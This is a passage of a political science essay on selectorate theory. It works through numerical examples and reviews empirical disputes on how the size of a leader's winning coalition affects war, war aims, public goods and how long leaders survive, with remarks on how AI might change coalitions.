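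Suppose a general can launch an attack with a 70 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth 10 to the country and failure −10, so the attack is worth 4 on average. The general cares about the war as much as the ruler does but expects to be dismissed after a failure. If dismissal means retirement, which is worth −5 to the general, the 30 per cent risk of it lowers the value of attacking by 1.5, and the attack is still worthwhile. If dismissal means execution, worth −100, the risk lowers the value by 30 and the general defends instead. The country then misses a good opportunity, because the general can avoid dismissal by defending, which reveals nothing about the general's ability.

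A general whom the ruler already blames for earlier defeats has the opposite problem, and will lose command unless the next battle goes well. If the general attacks with a 20 per cent chance of success, the country loses 6 on average, but the general's risk of execution falls from 100 to 80 per cent. That reduction is worth 20 to the general, who therefore attacks. Kedziora and Stone think this helps to explain why command tends to break down once an autocracy starts losing, and they contrast how Hitler and Churchill dealt with their generals.

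*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge, 2018) presents new data on relations between governments and their armies in wartime, which give this account some support. Regimes that coup-proof their armies, organising them so that they cannot seize power, were substantially less likely to win, as were states whose armies play a large role at home. Coup-proofing often involves promoting loyal officers over able ones and dividing forces that ought to fight together.

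The two explanations are compatible, because a ruler who depends on a few generals has good reason both to pay them and to fear them. But they have different implications for AI. If small-coalition leaders fight badly because they would rather spend the money on supporters, better weapons do not change that preference. If they fight badly because officers who fear for their careers or lives make poor decisions, giving some of those decisions to software could remove one of autocracies' main weaknesses in war.

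The idea that democracies win because they choose their wars carefully faces a separate difficulty. Kedziora and Stone point to research by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who found that democracies win more often both when they start wars and when they are targets. A target does not choose the enemy or the timing, so selectivity should help it less. But it can still choose to concede, and if weak democracies concede while strong ones resist, the democracies that fight will again be the likely winners.

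### When the target can refuse

The 1999 model leaves out most of the bargaining that Fearon considered central to war. If the leader who moves first decides not to fight, she can impose a settlement whose terms are fixed in advance, but she cannot ask for better terms that reflect her strength. Arena and Nicoletti replace this step with an ultimatum, in which one state names its terms and the other can accept them or fight. In their version, war becomes less likely as the coalition of the state making the demand grows, and more likely as the coalition of the state receiving it grows.

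In an example with 100 units at stake, state A moves first and has a 70 per cent chance of beating state B if both have small coalitions. Either state tries harder if it has a large coalition, which raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points. A leader who goes to war gives up 5 units if her coalition is small and 25 if it is large, including the risk to her office.

If the settlement terms are fixed at 50 each, A's leader fights when war is worth more than 50 to her. War is worth 70 − 5 = 65 if both coalitions are small, 60 − 5 = 55 if only B's is large, and 80 − 25 = 55 if only A's is large, so she fights in all three cases. If both are large, war is worth 70 − 25 = 45, and she takes the settlement. Peace therefore holds only between two democracies, as the 1999 article predicts.

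If A instead sets the terms and knows exactly what war is worth to B's leader, none of the four pairs fights. With two small coalitions, war is worth 30 − 5 = 25 to B. A can therefore demand 75, which B will just accept and which is more than the 65 A would expect from fighting. The same reasoning applies to the other three pairs. Three of the four pairs fought in the first version because the settlement did not reflect A's advantage. When the terms can adjust, the stronger side gets more without a war, and coalition size affects only how much more.

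Uncertainty brings war back. Suppose A knows only that B's cost lies somewhere between zero and a maximum M, with every value equally likely. To keep the averages the same as before, M is 10 for a small-coalition B and 50 for a large-coalition one. A can safely demand a share equal to its chance of winning, since B would not do better by fighting. If A demands y more than that, B refuses whenever its cost is below y, which happens with probability y/M. A gains y if B accepts and loses its own war cost, c, if B refuses. Its expected gain is

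y · (1 − y/M) − c · y/M

This is greatest when y = (M − c)/2, so the chance of war is (M − c)/(2M). If c is at least M, A makes the safe demand and there is no war.

| A's coalition | B's coalition | Result with fixed terms | A's demand if B can refuse | Chance of war if B can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | War | 72.5 | 25% |
| Small | Large | War | 82.5 | 45% |
| Large | Small | War | 80 | 0% |
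| Large | Large | Peace | 82.5 | 25% |

The example is much simpler than a full model of politics in both countries, but it reproduces the pattern that Arena and Nicoletti found. A large coalition makes A's leader more afraid of war, so she asks for less. A large coalition also makes B's leader more afraid of war on average, so A asks for more. Sometimes B's leader minds war less than A expected, and B fights. Two democracies are now as likely to go to war as two autocracies.

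A's chance of winning doesn't appear in the formula for the chance of war. Large-coalition leaders' extra effort improves the terms they can get, but in this version it does not make them safer from attack. An important part of the 1999 argument is that democracies are unattractive targets because they fight hard. That claim therefore depends on settlements being unable to adjust to strength.

The objection also assumes that a larger coalition in B makes the cost of war harder for outsiders to guess, as well as higher on average. If everyone in the example instead knew that a large-coalition B would bear a cost between 20 and 30, the average would still be 25, but the range would be as narrow as it was for a small coalition. A small-coalition A would then demand 80, B would always accept, and the chance of war would fall from 45 per cent to zero. Open debate might make a large-coalition government's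 resolve easier to judge, but it might also produce so many conflicting signals that a foreign leader misreads them.

The table suggests that AI's effect on war would depend on whose coalition it shrinks. When both states have large coalitions, the chance of war is 25 per cent. It rises to 45 per cent if only the state making demands becomes a small-coalition state, falls to zero if only the target does, and stays at 25 per cent if both do. These numbers come from the example's assumptions, but anyone claiming that smaller coalitions generally cause more wars would need to explain why shrinking the demanding state's coalition has a larger effect than shrinking the target's.

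### Rebuilding the model with bargaining

Selectorate theorists have responded to this problem in different ways. In the 2025 model by Valenzuela Correa and Smith, a leader decides whether to enter a dispute whose average result depends on her own effort. The opponent neither makes nor refuses offers, so the model does not address the objection. Schwarz (2022), in *Explaining patterns in the onset of interstate war*, accepts the criticism, corrects the selectorate model and combines it with the standard bargaining model of war.

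In the corrected model, competition for office can make a leader willing to gamble on war even if both sides know everything about each other and can trust each other's promises. Suppose two states have even chances of winning a war over 100 units, and each would lose 10 by fighting. State B will give up as much as 60 to avoid war, but state A's supporters will replace their leader unless she brings home at least 70. No settlement that B would accept can keep her in office, while war gives her an even chance of staying. She therefore fights, although her country could have had 60 for certain and can expect an average of only 40 from war.

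Whether a leader is in this position depends on her institutions, her country's resources, the balance of power, the costs of war and sudden changes in what her supporters want. Schwarz's model implies that pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies can both be peaceful. It also implies that democracies are not more peaceful in general, and that domestic trouble tempts them into conflict more than it tempts autocracies. Coalition size matters in the model, but a smaller coalition does not by itself make a country more warlike. If AI shrank the coalitions of two rival democracies at about the same time, they might move from a democratic peace to an autocratic one, though the danger of war could be greater while only one of them had changed.

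## What leaders fight for and the terms they settle on

The models in the last section assume a fixed prize of war and predict who will fight for it. But leaders also choose the prize. A leader who defeats a neighbour could annex a province, make the neighbour change its policies or install a new government, and leaders differ in which of these is most useful to them.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2006), in *Selection institutions and war aims*, argue that small-coalition leaders are more likely to seek territory because it adds to the state's resources. A victor who wants something other than territory has to worry that the loser will break the terms after the war. To deal with this risk, large-coalition leaders are more willing to fight on until they can remove the enemy leader.

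### Land and promises

The earlier example with a selectorate of 1,000 helps to explain why extra revenue appeals more to small-coalition leaders. The leader with ten supporters kept 72 per cent of revenue, and the leader with 400 kept 20 per cent. Those shares stay the same when revenue grows, so a province that yields $100 a year after governing costs (which AI might lower) adds $72 to the first leader's income and $20 to the second's. The extra revenue doesn't make either leader safer in office, because a challenger who took over would collect it too and can promise it to her own supporters.

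A victor can hold land with her own troops, but she needs the defeated government to carry out a policy, such as refusing shelter to rebels or leaving an alliance. That government may reverse the policy once her army has gone home.

A variant of the effort rule shows when removing the enemy leader is worth the trouble. Suppose the policy is worth v to each of the victor's supporters if it lasts. Let q be the chance that the defeated leader keeps the promise, and r the chance that a replacement would. Fighting on to remove the defeated leader costs X, which the victor could otherwise hand out. Her supporters prefer to fight on when

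(r − q) · v > X/W

If v is $20, X is $1,000, q is 40 per cent and r is 90 per cent, removal is worth $10 to each supporter, so it is justified only if the victor has more than 100 supporters. A victor with ten supporters would do better to take what spoils she can and go home.

Morrow and colleagues, who built the theory, tested their argument on the Militarized Interstate Dispute data, which record threats and uses of force between states and classify what each side wanted to change. They found only "some support" for it. The classification limits what any such test can show, because a state that wants a province for its harbour and a state that wants it for its taxes both count as seeking territory, although only the second fits the argument about resources.

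Fear that the enemy will break a peace agreement could also explain demands for regime change, even if coalition size plays no part. Reiter (2010) argues that a government that expects its enemy to break any agreement may ignore its losses and pursue total victory, because annexing or occupying the enemy, or replacing its regime, would prevent it from breaking the peace. Weisiger, in *Logics of War*, also traces particularly destructive wars to mistrust of the opponent's intentions. He thinks domestic politics explains them less well, since leaders find it harder to keep fighting for domestic reasons as a war grows more intense.

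The Soviet Union, a small-coalition state, fought all the way to Berlin in 1945, which fits Reiter and Weisiger's account better than the 2006 article's. The inequality can explain this only if the victor strongly mistrusts the enemy leader. If a lasting peace were worth $200 to each supporter and the enemy leader were certain to break it, a victor with only six supporters would fight on.

### Which defeated leaders can deliver

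The chance that a defeated leader keeps a promise depends partly on the size of her coalition. Suppose a concession costs each citizen $5 a year and the government has $1,000 to spend. A leader with ten supporters can compensate them all for $50. A leader with 400 would need $2,000, so she must break the promise or risk losing office, and anyone who replaced her would face the same choice.

The autocrat's promise is reliable only if the victor leaves her enough money to keep her supporters loyal. A victor who demands both heavy reparations and a change of policy may therefore not get either for long.

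The theory's founders concluded that, other things being equal, democratic victors are more likely to depose a defeated democrat than a defeated autocrat. The example above illustrates why. If the defeated leader is an autocrat with an 80 per cent chance of complying, replacing her raises that chance by only ten percentage points. Removal is then worth $2 to each of the victor's supporters, so it justifies its cost only if the victor has more than 500 of them. Historical evidence can do little to confirm the conclusion, because the theory expects weak democracies to back down rather than fight stronger ones, which would leave few cases of one democracy defeating another.

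A new leader who had to please most of the country would also be under pressure to drop the concession, so a democratic victor that wants the defeated country to follow some policy has a reason to install an autocrat. Two of the theory's founders have drawn this conclusion about American foreign policy, citing examples including the overthrow of Mohammad Mosaddegh in Iran in 1953 and of Jacobo Arbenz in Guatemala in 1954.

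A small coalition may therefore make a weak state easier to settle with, since its leader can accept little in return for concessions and be trusted to deliver them. If AI narrowed the coalitions of states that mostly receive demands, this would make peace more likely, though it would hurt their citizens.

### Who taxes the conquered

In an early draft of *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, Fearon (2008) makes the value of conquest depend on who taxes the conquered people and who gets the money.

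In his model, two countries have equal populations and each person earns 1 a year. A government can tax at most a share λ of that income, because people hide their earnings if the rate is higher. In peacetime it spends a share a of its maximum revenue on arms. War permanently cuts everyone's income from 1 to β, and the winner takes all of the loser's territory and no longer needs an army.

A victorious autocrat taxes both countries at the full rate and keeps the proceeds. A full democracy gives the conquered people the same rights as its own citizens, so it collects no tribute and its citizens gain only by no longer paying for defence. A colonialist democracy, as Fearon calls it, taxes the conquered at the full rate and divides the money among its citizens.

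The table gives his formulas for yearly income, with illustrative numbers for a maximum tax rate of 30 per cent (λ = 0.3), a war that destroys 10 per cent of income (β = 0.9) and a peacetime army that takes 20 per cent of revenue (a = 0.2).

| Outcome | Autocrat | Citizen of a full democracy | Citizen of a colonialist democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a war | 2βλ = 0.54 | β = 0.90 | β(1 + λ) = 1.17 |
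| Stays at peace | (1 − a)λ = 0.24 | 1 − aλ = 0.94 | 1 − aλ = 0.94 |
| Loses to a full democracy | 0 | β = 0.90 | β = 0.90 |
| Loses to any other state | 0 | β(1 − λ) = 0.63 | β(1 − λ) = 0.63 |

The autocrat's income comes from taxing a whole country, so incomes are best compared within each column. Victory more than doubles an autocrat's income, and defeat leaves her with nothing. A citizen of a full democracy is slightly worse off after a war even if victory is certain, because the war costs 10 per cent of income and the army cost only 6. Two such democracies have no reason to attack each other and therefore no reason to arm. Fearon allows for one exception, in which a poor democracy conquers a rich one so that its voters can redistribute the larger tax base.

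A full democracy may still be tempted to attack an autocracy to save on defence. Fearon points out that supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq claimed that war would be cheaper and more effective than continuing to deter Saddam Hussein while sanctions fell apart. But this motive leads to war only if war is very cheap, and Fearon concedes that this is arguably hard to reconcile with how often democracies and autocracies have fought.

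In Fearon's account, a victorious democracy gains by turning a dangerous autocracy into a democracy that poses no threat, whereas selectorate theory gives the victor a reason to keep the loser's coalition small. Which account fits a particular war may depend on whether the victor fears invasion or wants a specific concession.

The last column of the table is difficult for selectorate theory to explain. The two democracies can have the same winning coalition and selectorate at home, yet conquest makes one's citizens slightly poorer and raises the income of the other's by about a quarter. The difference comes from how voters think they may treat conquered people, which W doesn't measure. Dividing the gains among millions of citizens also doesn't make them trivial when there are millions of conquered people to tax.

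The colonialist democracy may even be readier to fight than the autocracy, depending on how people value income. Take the numbers in the table and suppose each is deciding whether to attack an autocracy. If people value income in proportion to its size, the autocrat needs a 44 per cent chance of winning to prefer war to peace, and the democratic citizen needs 57 per cent. If people value income by its square root, so that losing a given amount hurts more than gaining it helps, the autocrat needs 67 per cent and the citizen 61 per cent.

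### When supporters share the spoils

Fearon also objects that the selectorate results on war effort depend heavily on the assumption that the winning coalition cannot take a disproportionate share of the benefits of victory. The newer model by Valenzuela Correa and Smith keeps this assumption. In it, the leader may have a private stake in the dispute, but the outcome is worth the same to every member of society, whether in the coalition or not.

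Adding spoils to the effort rule shows how much the assumption matters. As an illustration, let Z be the spoils that a leader would divide among her supporters after a victory, on top of the benefit v that everyone receives. Supporters now prefer the effort when

v + Z/W > R/W, or W > (R − Z)/v

With R at $1,000 and v at $20, the threshold without spoils was 50 supporters. Spoils of $900 lower it to five. If the spoils are worth $1,000 or more, they cover the cost of the effort, and even the smallest coalition will favour it. If the leader kept half of the $900 for herself, the threshold would be about 28.

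Spoils matter less when extra spending improves the odds of victory without guaranteeing it. If spending $1,000 raises the chance of victory by 25 percentage points, supporters compare (v + Z/W)/4 with R/W, and the threshold coalition size becomes (4R − Z)/v. Spoils of $900 lower that threshold only from 200 supporters to 155, and spoils would have to reach $4,000 before every leader would spend the money. Small-coalition leaders should therefore fight hardest when the spoils are large and extra spending is likely to secure them. They would still rather save their money in a close war over modest spoils.

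The extension supports the part of premise 1 about motives. With $900 in spoils and ten supporters, victory is worth $110 to each supporter, $90 of it from plunder. With 400 supporters, it is worth $22.25 to each, $2.25 of it from plunder. But the extension weakens the claim that small-coalition leaders are feeble opponents, at least when there is plunder to win.

Fearon also objects that in the selectorate model, supporters who replace their leader lose the value of the victory, although the war is over by the time they choose. Real voters keep what the war has won even if they replace the leader. Winston Churchill lost a general election within three months of Germany's surrender in 1945, and this left the British no less secure from Germany. But a new leader could cancel a mining concession in conquered land and give it to someone else. Spoils of that kind give supporters a continuing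 reason to keep the leader who granted them, so a small-coalition leader may gain more security in office from a profitable war than a large-coalition leader gains from a successful defence of the whole country.

### Iran in 1941

British and Soviet armies invaded neutral Iran in August 1941, two months after Germany attacked the Soviet Union. The invasion allows a useful comparison because Britain, a large-coalition state, and the Soviet Union, a small-coalition state, fought the same opponent at the same time.

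Their stated aim was to change Iranian policy. Brewminate, a history website, quotes a July 1941 telegram in which the Government of India called Iran the "centre of German intrigue in Asia". Britain and the Soviet Union pressed Iran's ruler, Reza Shah, to expel all Germans, and cited his failure to do so as justification for the invasion. *Between Soviet Scylla and British Charybdis* calls this a "relatively hollow pretext". The Allies also wanted a supply route to the Soviet Union and, according to The National Interest's *Iran Was Brought Into World War II By Force*, to secure Iran's oil fields.

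Britain annexed nothing but took a close interest in who ruled, much as the 2006 article would predict. Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, proposed restoring Iran's previous dynasty, the Qajars. According to Bakhash (2016), the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, was lukewarm at first, but the plan almost became official policy after the invasion. Instead, Reza Shah abdicated in September in favour of his son, whom Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history* describes as "much more compliant".

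The Soviet Union showed more interest in land. According to The National Interest, it broke its promise to withdraw after Germany's defeat and built up two separatist republics on Iran's border. Iran complained to the United Nations, and its prime minister agreed to an oil concession for Moscow while Soviet troops were still in the country. The troops left in May 1946, and the Iranian parliament rejected the concession in 1947. The prime minister had promised something he could not deliver without parliament's approval, which is the difficulty Morrow and colleagues describe.

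The case is still not a real test of the theory, because the theory's founders chose it as an illustration. Both invaders helped bring about the Shah's abdication, so the large-coalition state was not alone in wanting to remove an uncooperative ruler. The needs of the war against Germany also explain most of what the invaders did in 1941, without any reference to coalitions. The Shah's fall is itself odd, since as an autocrat he should have been well placed to give up the Germans and keep his throne. The National Interest's explanation is that he badly overestimated his leverage.

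### The United States in 1898

When the United States went to war with Spain over Cuba in 1898, Congress promised not to annex the island. The peace treaty nevertheless gave the United States the Philippines and Puerto Rico, and it annexed Hawaii during the war. Most American women and many Black men could not vote, but the president needed millions of votes to win office, so the United States was a large-coalition state by any ordinary standard. Selectorate theory would predict that such a state would seek policy concessions from Spain rather than territory.

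Fearon describes how Americans argued about this at the time. Carl Schurz, a leading opponent of annexation, had written in 1893 that the country should acquire foreign territory only to admit it as new states with equal rights. Other opponents warned that ruling subjects abroad would undermine liberty at home. Supporters appealed to strategic necessity, commercial advantage and the "white man's burden", but even they generally accepted, at least in public, that a colony had to benefit its inhabitants and eventually lead to self-government.

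This debate is much closer to Fearon's model than to the argument about coalition size. The two camps lived under the same constitution and competed for the same voters, but disagreed about whether a democracy could rule people who had no vote. Fearon thinks the opponents are part of the reason the United States never built an empire like those of the European powers. Britain and France also had democratic institutions, but they did build such empires. Fearon notes that people at first justified these empires partly by the wealth they expected to extract.

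A defender of selectorate theory could reply that the annexed land was a public good, because the Philippines offered naval bases and trade that might benefit the whole country. That is a reasonable reading of the strategic argument, but if an annexation counts as security when a democracy carries it out and as plunder when an autocracy does, no annexation can count against the theory. A fairer test would be whether the land, contracts and customs revenue of a new colony went to a few insiders or to the public.

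## How well the evidence supports the theory

Governments don't publish lists of the people their leaders need, so researchers infer W, the size of that group, from things they can observe. The Logic of Political Survival, the 2003 book by the founders of selectorate theory, gives a country one point for each of four conditions: civilians govern, the chief executive does not inherit the office, the chief executive does not win it in an unopposed election, and stable political groups compete for influence. Data for three of these conditions come from Polity, a standard set of democracy scores, and data for the other were compiled by Arthur Banks. The total is divided by four, which gives an index with five possible values. India's score of 0.75, for example, means that it meets three of the conditions.

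The index of S is even coarser, with one value for countries without a legislature, one for appointed legislatures and one for elected ones. In the longer 2006 version of their article, Clarke and Stone report that the book's measures of W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean they always move together. Tests that use these measures therefore cannot separate the effect of a small coalition from the loyalty effect.

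The theory's founders called their measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to reveal broad tendencies. The measures are much less useful for the argument about AI, because Premise 4 is about coalitions that might shrink without a change in a country's rules. The index records those rules and does not count coalition members, so a civilian dictator who dismissed half of her inner circle would keep the same score.

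A newer index has much finer steps, taking thousands of values between 0 and 1. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) build it from V-Dem, which surveys experts about politics in almost every country, going back to 1789. They average four scores: the autonomy of the body that monitors elections, the autonomy of opposition parties, the barriers that parties face, and whether power passes within a family, an army or a single party.

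In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), the same authors compared this index with eight common measures of regime type, to see which best accounted for 30 measures of what governments provide. The index generally did best, even among nondemocracies alone. This is some of the better evidence that coalition size is distinct from democracy. But independent parties and election monitors are also features of democracy, and when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith repeated their study of institutional change with a Polity democracy score, they got similar results.

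That study also suggests leaders adjust their coalitions deliberately. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated each leader's risk of a revolution or a coup from her health, her time in office, the economy and existing institutions. They looked at how W changed from the year before to two years after. Leaders tended to widen their coalitions when the masses were the greater threat and to narrow them when insiders were. These estimated risks predicted institutional change at least as well as actual coups and revolutions.

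### The dispute over democracy

The original index of W correlates with democracy at about 0.8, so large coalitions could look beneficial merely because democracies are. The founders tried to rule this out by controlling for democracy, but they used only the part of the democracy score that W and S do not predict. Clarke and Stone show that this gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out.

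The algebra is short. Suppose an outcome y depends on W and on democracy, D, so that y = aW + bD. Suppose also that D = gW + e, where e is the part of democracy that W does not predict. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (a + bg)W + be

A regression that uses e in place of D therefore estimates the effect of W as a + bg, but the effect with democracy held constant is a. The term bg is the part of democracy's effect that is counted as W's because the two are correlated.

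The founders treated income the same way, which inflated some results even more. In one regression, moving from the smallest to the largest coalition appeared to raise a country's savings rate by 12.6 percentage points. Clarke and Stone break this into 23.0 points from income, −7.8 from democracy and −2.6 from coalition size (W) itself, the last of which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The founders argued in their defence that democracy is itself a product of W, the size of the winning coalition. If they are right, a + bg is the total effect of a large coalition, including any effect it has by making a country more democratic. But the book claimed an effect that holds apart from democracy, and a + bg does not measure that. The defence is also weaker for income, since a country may be rich for reasons unrelated to its leader's coalition.

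Clarke and Stone reran the book's regressions with democracy and income themselves as controls. The table shows the apparent effect of moving from the smallest to the largest coalition.

| Outcome | Estimate in the book | Estimate with proper controls |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending, percentage points of GDP | +2.3 | −4.5 |
| Life expectancy, years | +13.5 | +2.7 |
| Illiteracy, percentage points | −36.4 | −12.6 |
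| Political rights, on a seven-point scale | +5.9 | +1.2 |

Of the 70 results checked, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. In 20 of the remaining 37, the original method had at least doubled the apparent effect. Health and education held up best, with seven of ten health measures and three of four education measures still significant. The three measures of private goods (corruption, black markets and construction, which can hide payments to friends) all lost significance. Premise 1 depends heavily on private goods, so these failures damage the argument about AI more than a smaller effect on life expectancy does.

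The results on war changed most. The book found that countries with large coalitions went to war less often. The sign reversed in all three models that Clarke and Stone reran, and in one of them large coalitions were significantly associated with more war. This undercuts the simpler idea that a country becomes more warlike as its leader's coalition shrinks. It does not contradict the 1999 article, which predicts peace between democracies but not fewer wars overall.

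Bad data might have hidden a true relationship, so Clarke and Stone also tried another measure of W/S, the share of the electorate that voted for the parties in government. The political scientist G. Bingham Powell had developed it for a study of elections. Of 32 tests, two supported selectorate theory, ten significantly contradicted it, 17 were inconclusive and three had too little data. I would give these results less weight than the reruns because Powell's data cover only 20 democracies and record how many votes a government received, which may be many more than it needed.

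The founders replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008). They accepted the statistical criticism and ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy that W leaves out. W had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than those other elements did.

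Clarke and Stone controlled for the whole democracy score, which shares three of W's four components, so their tests measure only the effect W has beyond that of democracy. The founders used different controls in their new tests and attributed the effects of the shared components to W. If competitive elections improve schools, one side will call this an effect of democracy and the other an effect of coalition size, and regressions can't settle which description is better. Both sets of results are compatible with a link between large coalitions and better health and education. Whether small coalitions bring more private goods is still disputed.

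### How long leaders last

If selectorate theory is right, W and S should predict how long leaders stay in office. The course notes *Selectorate theory* describe Ryan Kennedy's 2009 study of this relationship. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) cites Kennedy's article on how hard it is to measure the theory's key concepts. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* likewise argues that flawed measures of W and S cast doubt on the 2003 book's claims about rulers' survival.

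Even with better measures, cause and effect would be hard to separate, because a leader's survival can also shape institutions. A ruler who has held power for 20 years has had time to ban rival parties, so a small coalition may be a result of her long rule as well as a cause of it.

Illness allows a cleaner test, since leaders don't choose to become terminally ill. Supporters stay loyal partly because they expect the leader to reward them in future, so their loyalty should weaken when they learn that she is dying. In *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) used new data on leaders' health to test how chronic illness and coalition size together affect whether leaders are removed. The pattern they report is strongest in small-coalition systems, where supporters have the most private goods to lose.

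Robert Mugabe's fall in Zimbabwe illustrates the mechanism. He ruled for 37 years and kept the loyalty of the army and the elite while the economy collapsed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute the eventual loss of that loyalty to his declining health and to fears that his wife would succeed him.

### When the rules do not decide who rules

In a dictatorship without a working procedure for replacing the leader, it may be unclear who belongs to the selectorate. Hanson and Gallagher add that the number of supporters may matter less than who they are. China turned from central planning towards markets after 1978, and Vietnam from 1986. Neither shift coincided with a change in W or S as the 2003 book measures them.

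South Korea and Taiwan also grew quickly under authoritarian governments. Hanson and Gallagher argue that these governments' coalitions were no larger than those of their communist neighbours, and attribute the difference in growth to what the elites in each coalition wanted. The standard model cannot explain this because it assumes that everyone in the selectorate values public and private goods in the same way. Replacing a general with an exporter who depends on foreign trade would leave W unchanged, but the exporter might be far more reluctant to go to war.

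Hanson and Gallagher's other main objection is that the basic model gives no influence to people outside the coalition, even though they can revolt. East Asian governments gave such people schools and economic growth while denying them political freedoms. Selectorate theory groups all of these benefits as public goods, and Hanson and Gallagher consider part of the resulting prediction circular, namely that political rights are greatest where many people take part in choosing the ruler.

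V-Dem researchers have since tried to identify supporters more directly. They define a support group as people who back the regime and whose withdrawal would substantially increase its chance of losing power. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, review a study that uses these data for 1789 to 2020. Regimes with larger support coalitions lasted longer, even among autocracies. With the number of supporters held constant, an otherwise average regime backed by one social group had about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4 per cent for a regime backed by ten or more groups. If those rates stayed constant, about 35 per cent of regimes backed by one group would survive a decade, compared with more than 66 per cent of those backed by ten or more.

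This does not necessarily contradict the idea that a small coalition keeps a leader safe, because a regime can last while its leaders are insecure. For example, a ruling party can stay in power while replacing its chairman every five years. The data also cover every important group of supporters, which may include more people than W. Larger support coalitions were associated with fewer breakdowns from popular uprisings, but not from military coups.

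### Comparing dictatorships

Comparisons among dictatorships are especially useful for testing premise 1 because they largely set aside the difference between democracy and autocracy. In *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, Peceny and Butler (2004) argue that an explanation of the democratic peace deserves more confidence if it also explains how particular kinds of autocracy behave. They cite earlier work, based on a classification by Barbara Geddes, which found that single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies. Selectorate theory can explain this if leaders of single-party regimes must satisfy more people than personal dictators do.

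Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, offers a rival explanation, in which a regime's belligerence depends on whether insiders can punish the leader and what they think of war. Civilian officials tend to be more sceptical of force than the officers who support a military junta. In a personal dictatorship, neither group can effectively punish the leader. Weeks found that civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

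Much of Weeks's argument fits selectorate theory, though it uses different terms. The loyalty effect should be strong in a personal dictatorship, which would leave insiders little power to punish the leader. The officers' attitude to force is harder to fit into the theory. Weeks would expect a junta to start more disputes than a party committee even if each had 15 members. A study of more than 2,500 leaders by Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam gives this idea some support. It found that leaders with military service but no combat experience were the most likely to initiate armed conflict.

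In *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, Kim (2016) suspects that dangerous neighbours explain much of the apparent aggression of military regimes. A state with a contested border builds a large army, which can then seize power, and the border also gives the state more occasions to fight. Once Kim controlled for territorial rivalries, military regimes were no longer significantly more likely than civilian ones to start disputes.

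Other researchers disagree about the ranking and the reasons. Brian Lai and Dan Slater argue that military rulers start disputes to rally support because they lack a strong party to keep them in power. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans emphasise what happens to rulers after they lose power.

| Study | Conflict studied | Most likely to fight | Least likely to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Slater | Starting disputes | Military regimes | Civilian regimes |
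| Weeks | Starting disputes | Personal dictatorships | Civilian regimes with powerful elites |
| Debs and Goemans | Involvement in war | Military dictators and monarchs | Civilian dictators and democratic leaders |
| Kim | Starting disputes or crises | Civilian personal dictatorships | Monarchies |

Monarchies are hard to explain by coalition size (W) alone. Selectorate theorists say that monarchies and personal dictatorships both have small coalitions, yet Kim finds the two at opposite ends of the scale. A monarchy also has a small selectorate, which weakens the loyalty effect and may make a king more careful. But the theory describes juntas the same way, so it would need another reason for any difference between juntas and monarchies.

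Kim's argument about borders also applies to coalition size. External threats can concentrate power in a few hands and make war more likely, so small coalitions and wars may occur together even if neither causes the other. If AI shrank the leader's coalition in a country with settled borders, past wars fought by threatened dictatorships might be a poor guide to what that leader would do.

### What defeat costs a leader

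The 1999 account of selectivity assumes that defeat endangers large-coalition leaders more than small-coalition ones. Debs and Goemans found nearly the reverse. According to Kim's summary, dictators' survival in office was more sensitive to a war's outcome than democratic leaders' survival was. Earlier work by Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza suggested the same.

These findings can be consistent with the founders' evidence that defeated autocrats lose office less often than defeated democrats. Suppose a democratic leader has a 30 per cent chance of losing office in an ordinary year and a 35 per cent chance after a defeat, while an autocrat's chance rises from 5 to 20 per cent. The defeated autocrat is still less likely to lose office than the defeated democrat, but defeat adds 15 percentage points to the autocrat's risk and only five to the democrat's.

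A leader deciding whether to fight should care about the added risk of removal, so that is what d now stands for in the earlier formula, p > dL/(b + dL). If victory is worth 20 and losing office costs 100, the democrat needs a 20 per cent chance of winning and the autocrat needs 43 per cent. If the autocrat faces prison or death, so that losing office costs her 400, she needs 75 per cent. On these numbers, the small-coalition leader should be much more selective about which wars to fight.

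Yet the 2004 tests found that large-coalition leaders were more selective about which wars they fought. Anderson and Souva (2010) also report support for that claim in *The Accountability Effects of Political Institutions and Capitalism on Interstate Conflict*, where they tested it alongside the idea that capitalism makes leaders accountable by making them depend on the public for revenue. The pattern may therefore be real even if fear of removal after a defeat does not explain it. Public debate or better military advice, for example, might keep large-coalition leaders out of wars they would lose.

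Fear of losing office can also push a leader into war, because conceding may be dangerous too. Debs and Goemans argue that rulers who expect harsh punishment after losing office are less willing to make the concessions that would keep the peace, and they found that military dictators and monarchs faced worse fates than civilian dictators. If conceding would add ten percentage points to the autocrat's risk of removal, the chance of winning she needs to choose war falls from 75 to 25 per cent. A small-coalition leader's caution may therefore depend less on how safely she could survive a defeat than on whether her supporters would punish her more for losing a war or for backing down.

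## Supporters leaders must please and people whose work they need

The people who can punish a leader for losing a war often don't fight in it. An army may depend on conscripts who have no say in who governs, and retired voters help choose a government they do no work for. Premise 2, that coalitions are broad partly because leaders need many people's work, holds only if needing people's work gives leaders a reason to seek their support or makes that support harder to do without.

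### Three kinds of dependence

A government can depend on people in three ways. Supporters, who make up the winning coalition (W), keep the leader in office. Needed labour means the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose work the state requires. Potential rebels could bring the state down by strike, mutiny or revolt. Some people belong to all three groups and others to only one.

| Person | Does the leader need their support? | Does the state need their work? | Could they help to bring the state down? |
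|---|---|---|---|
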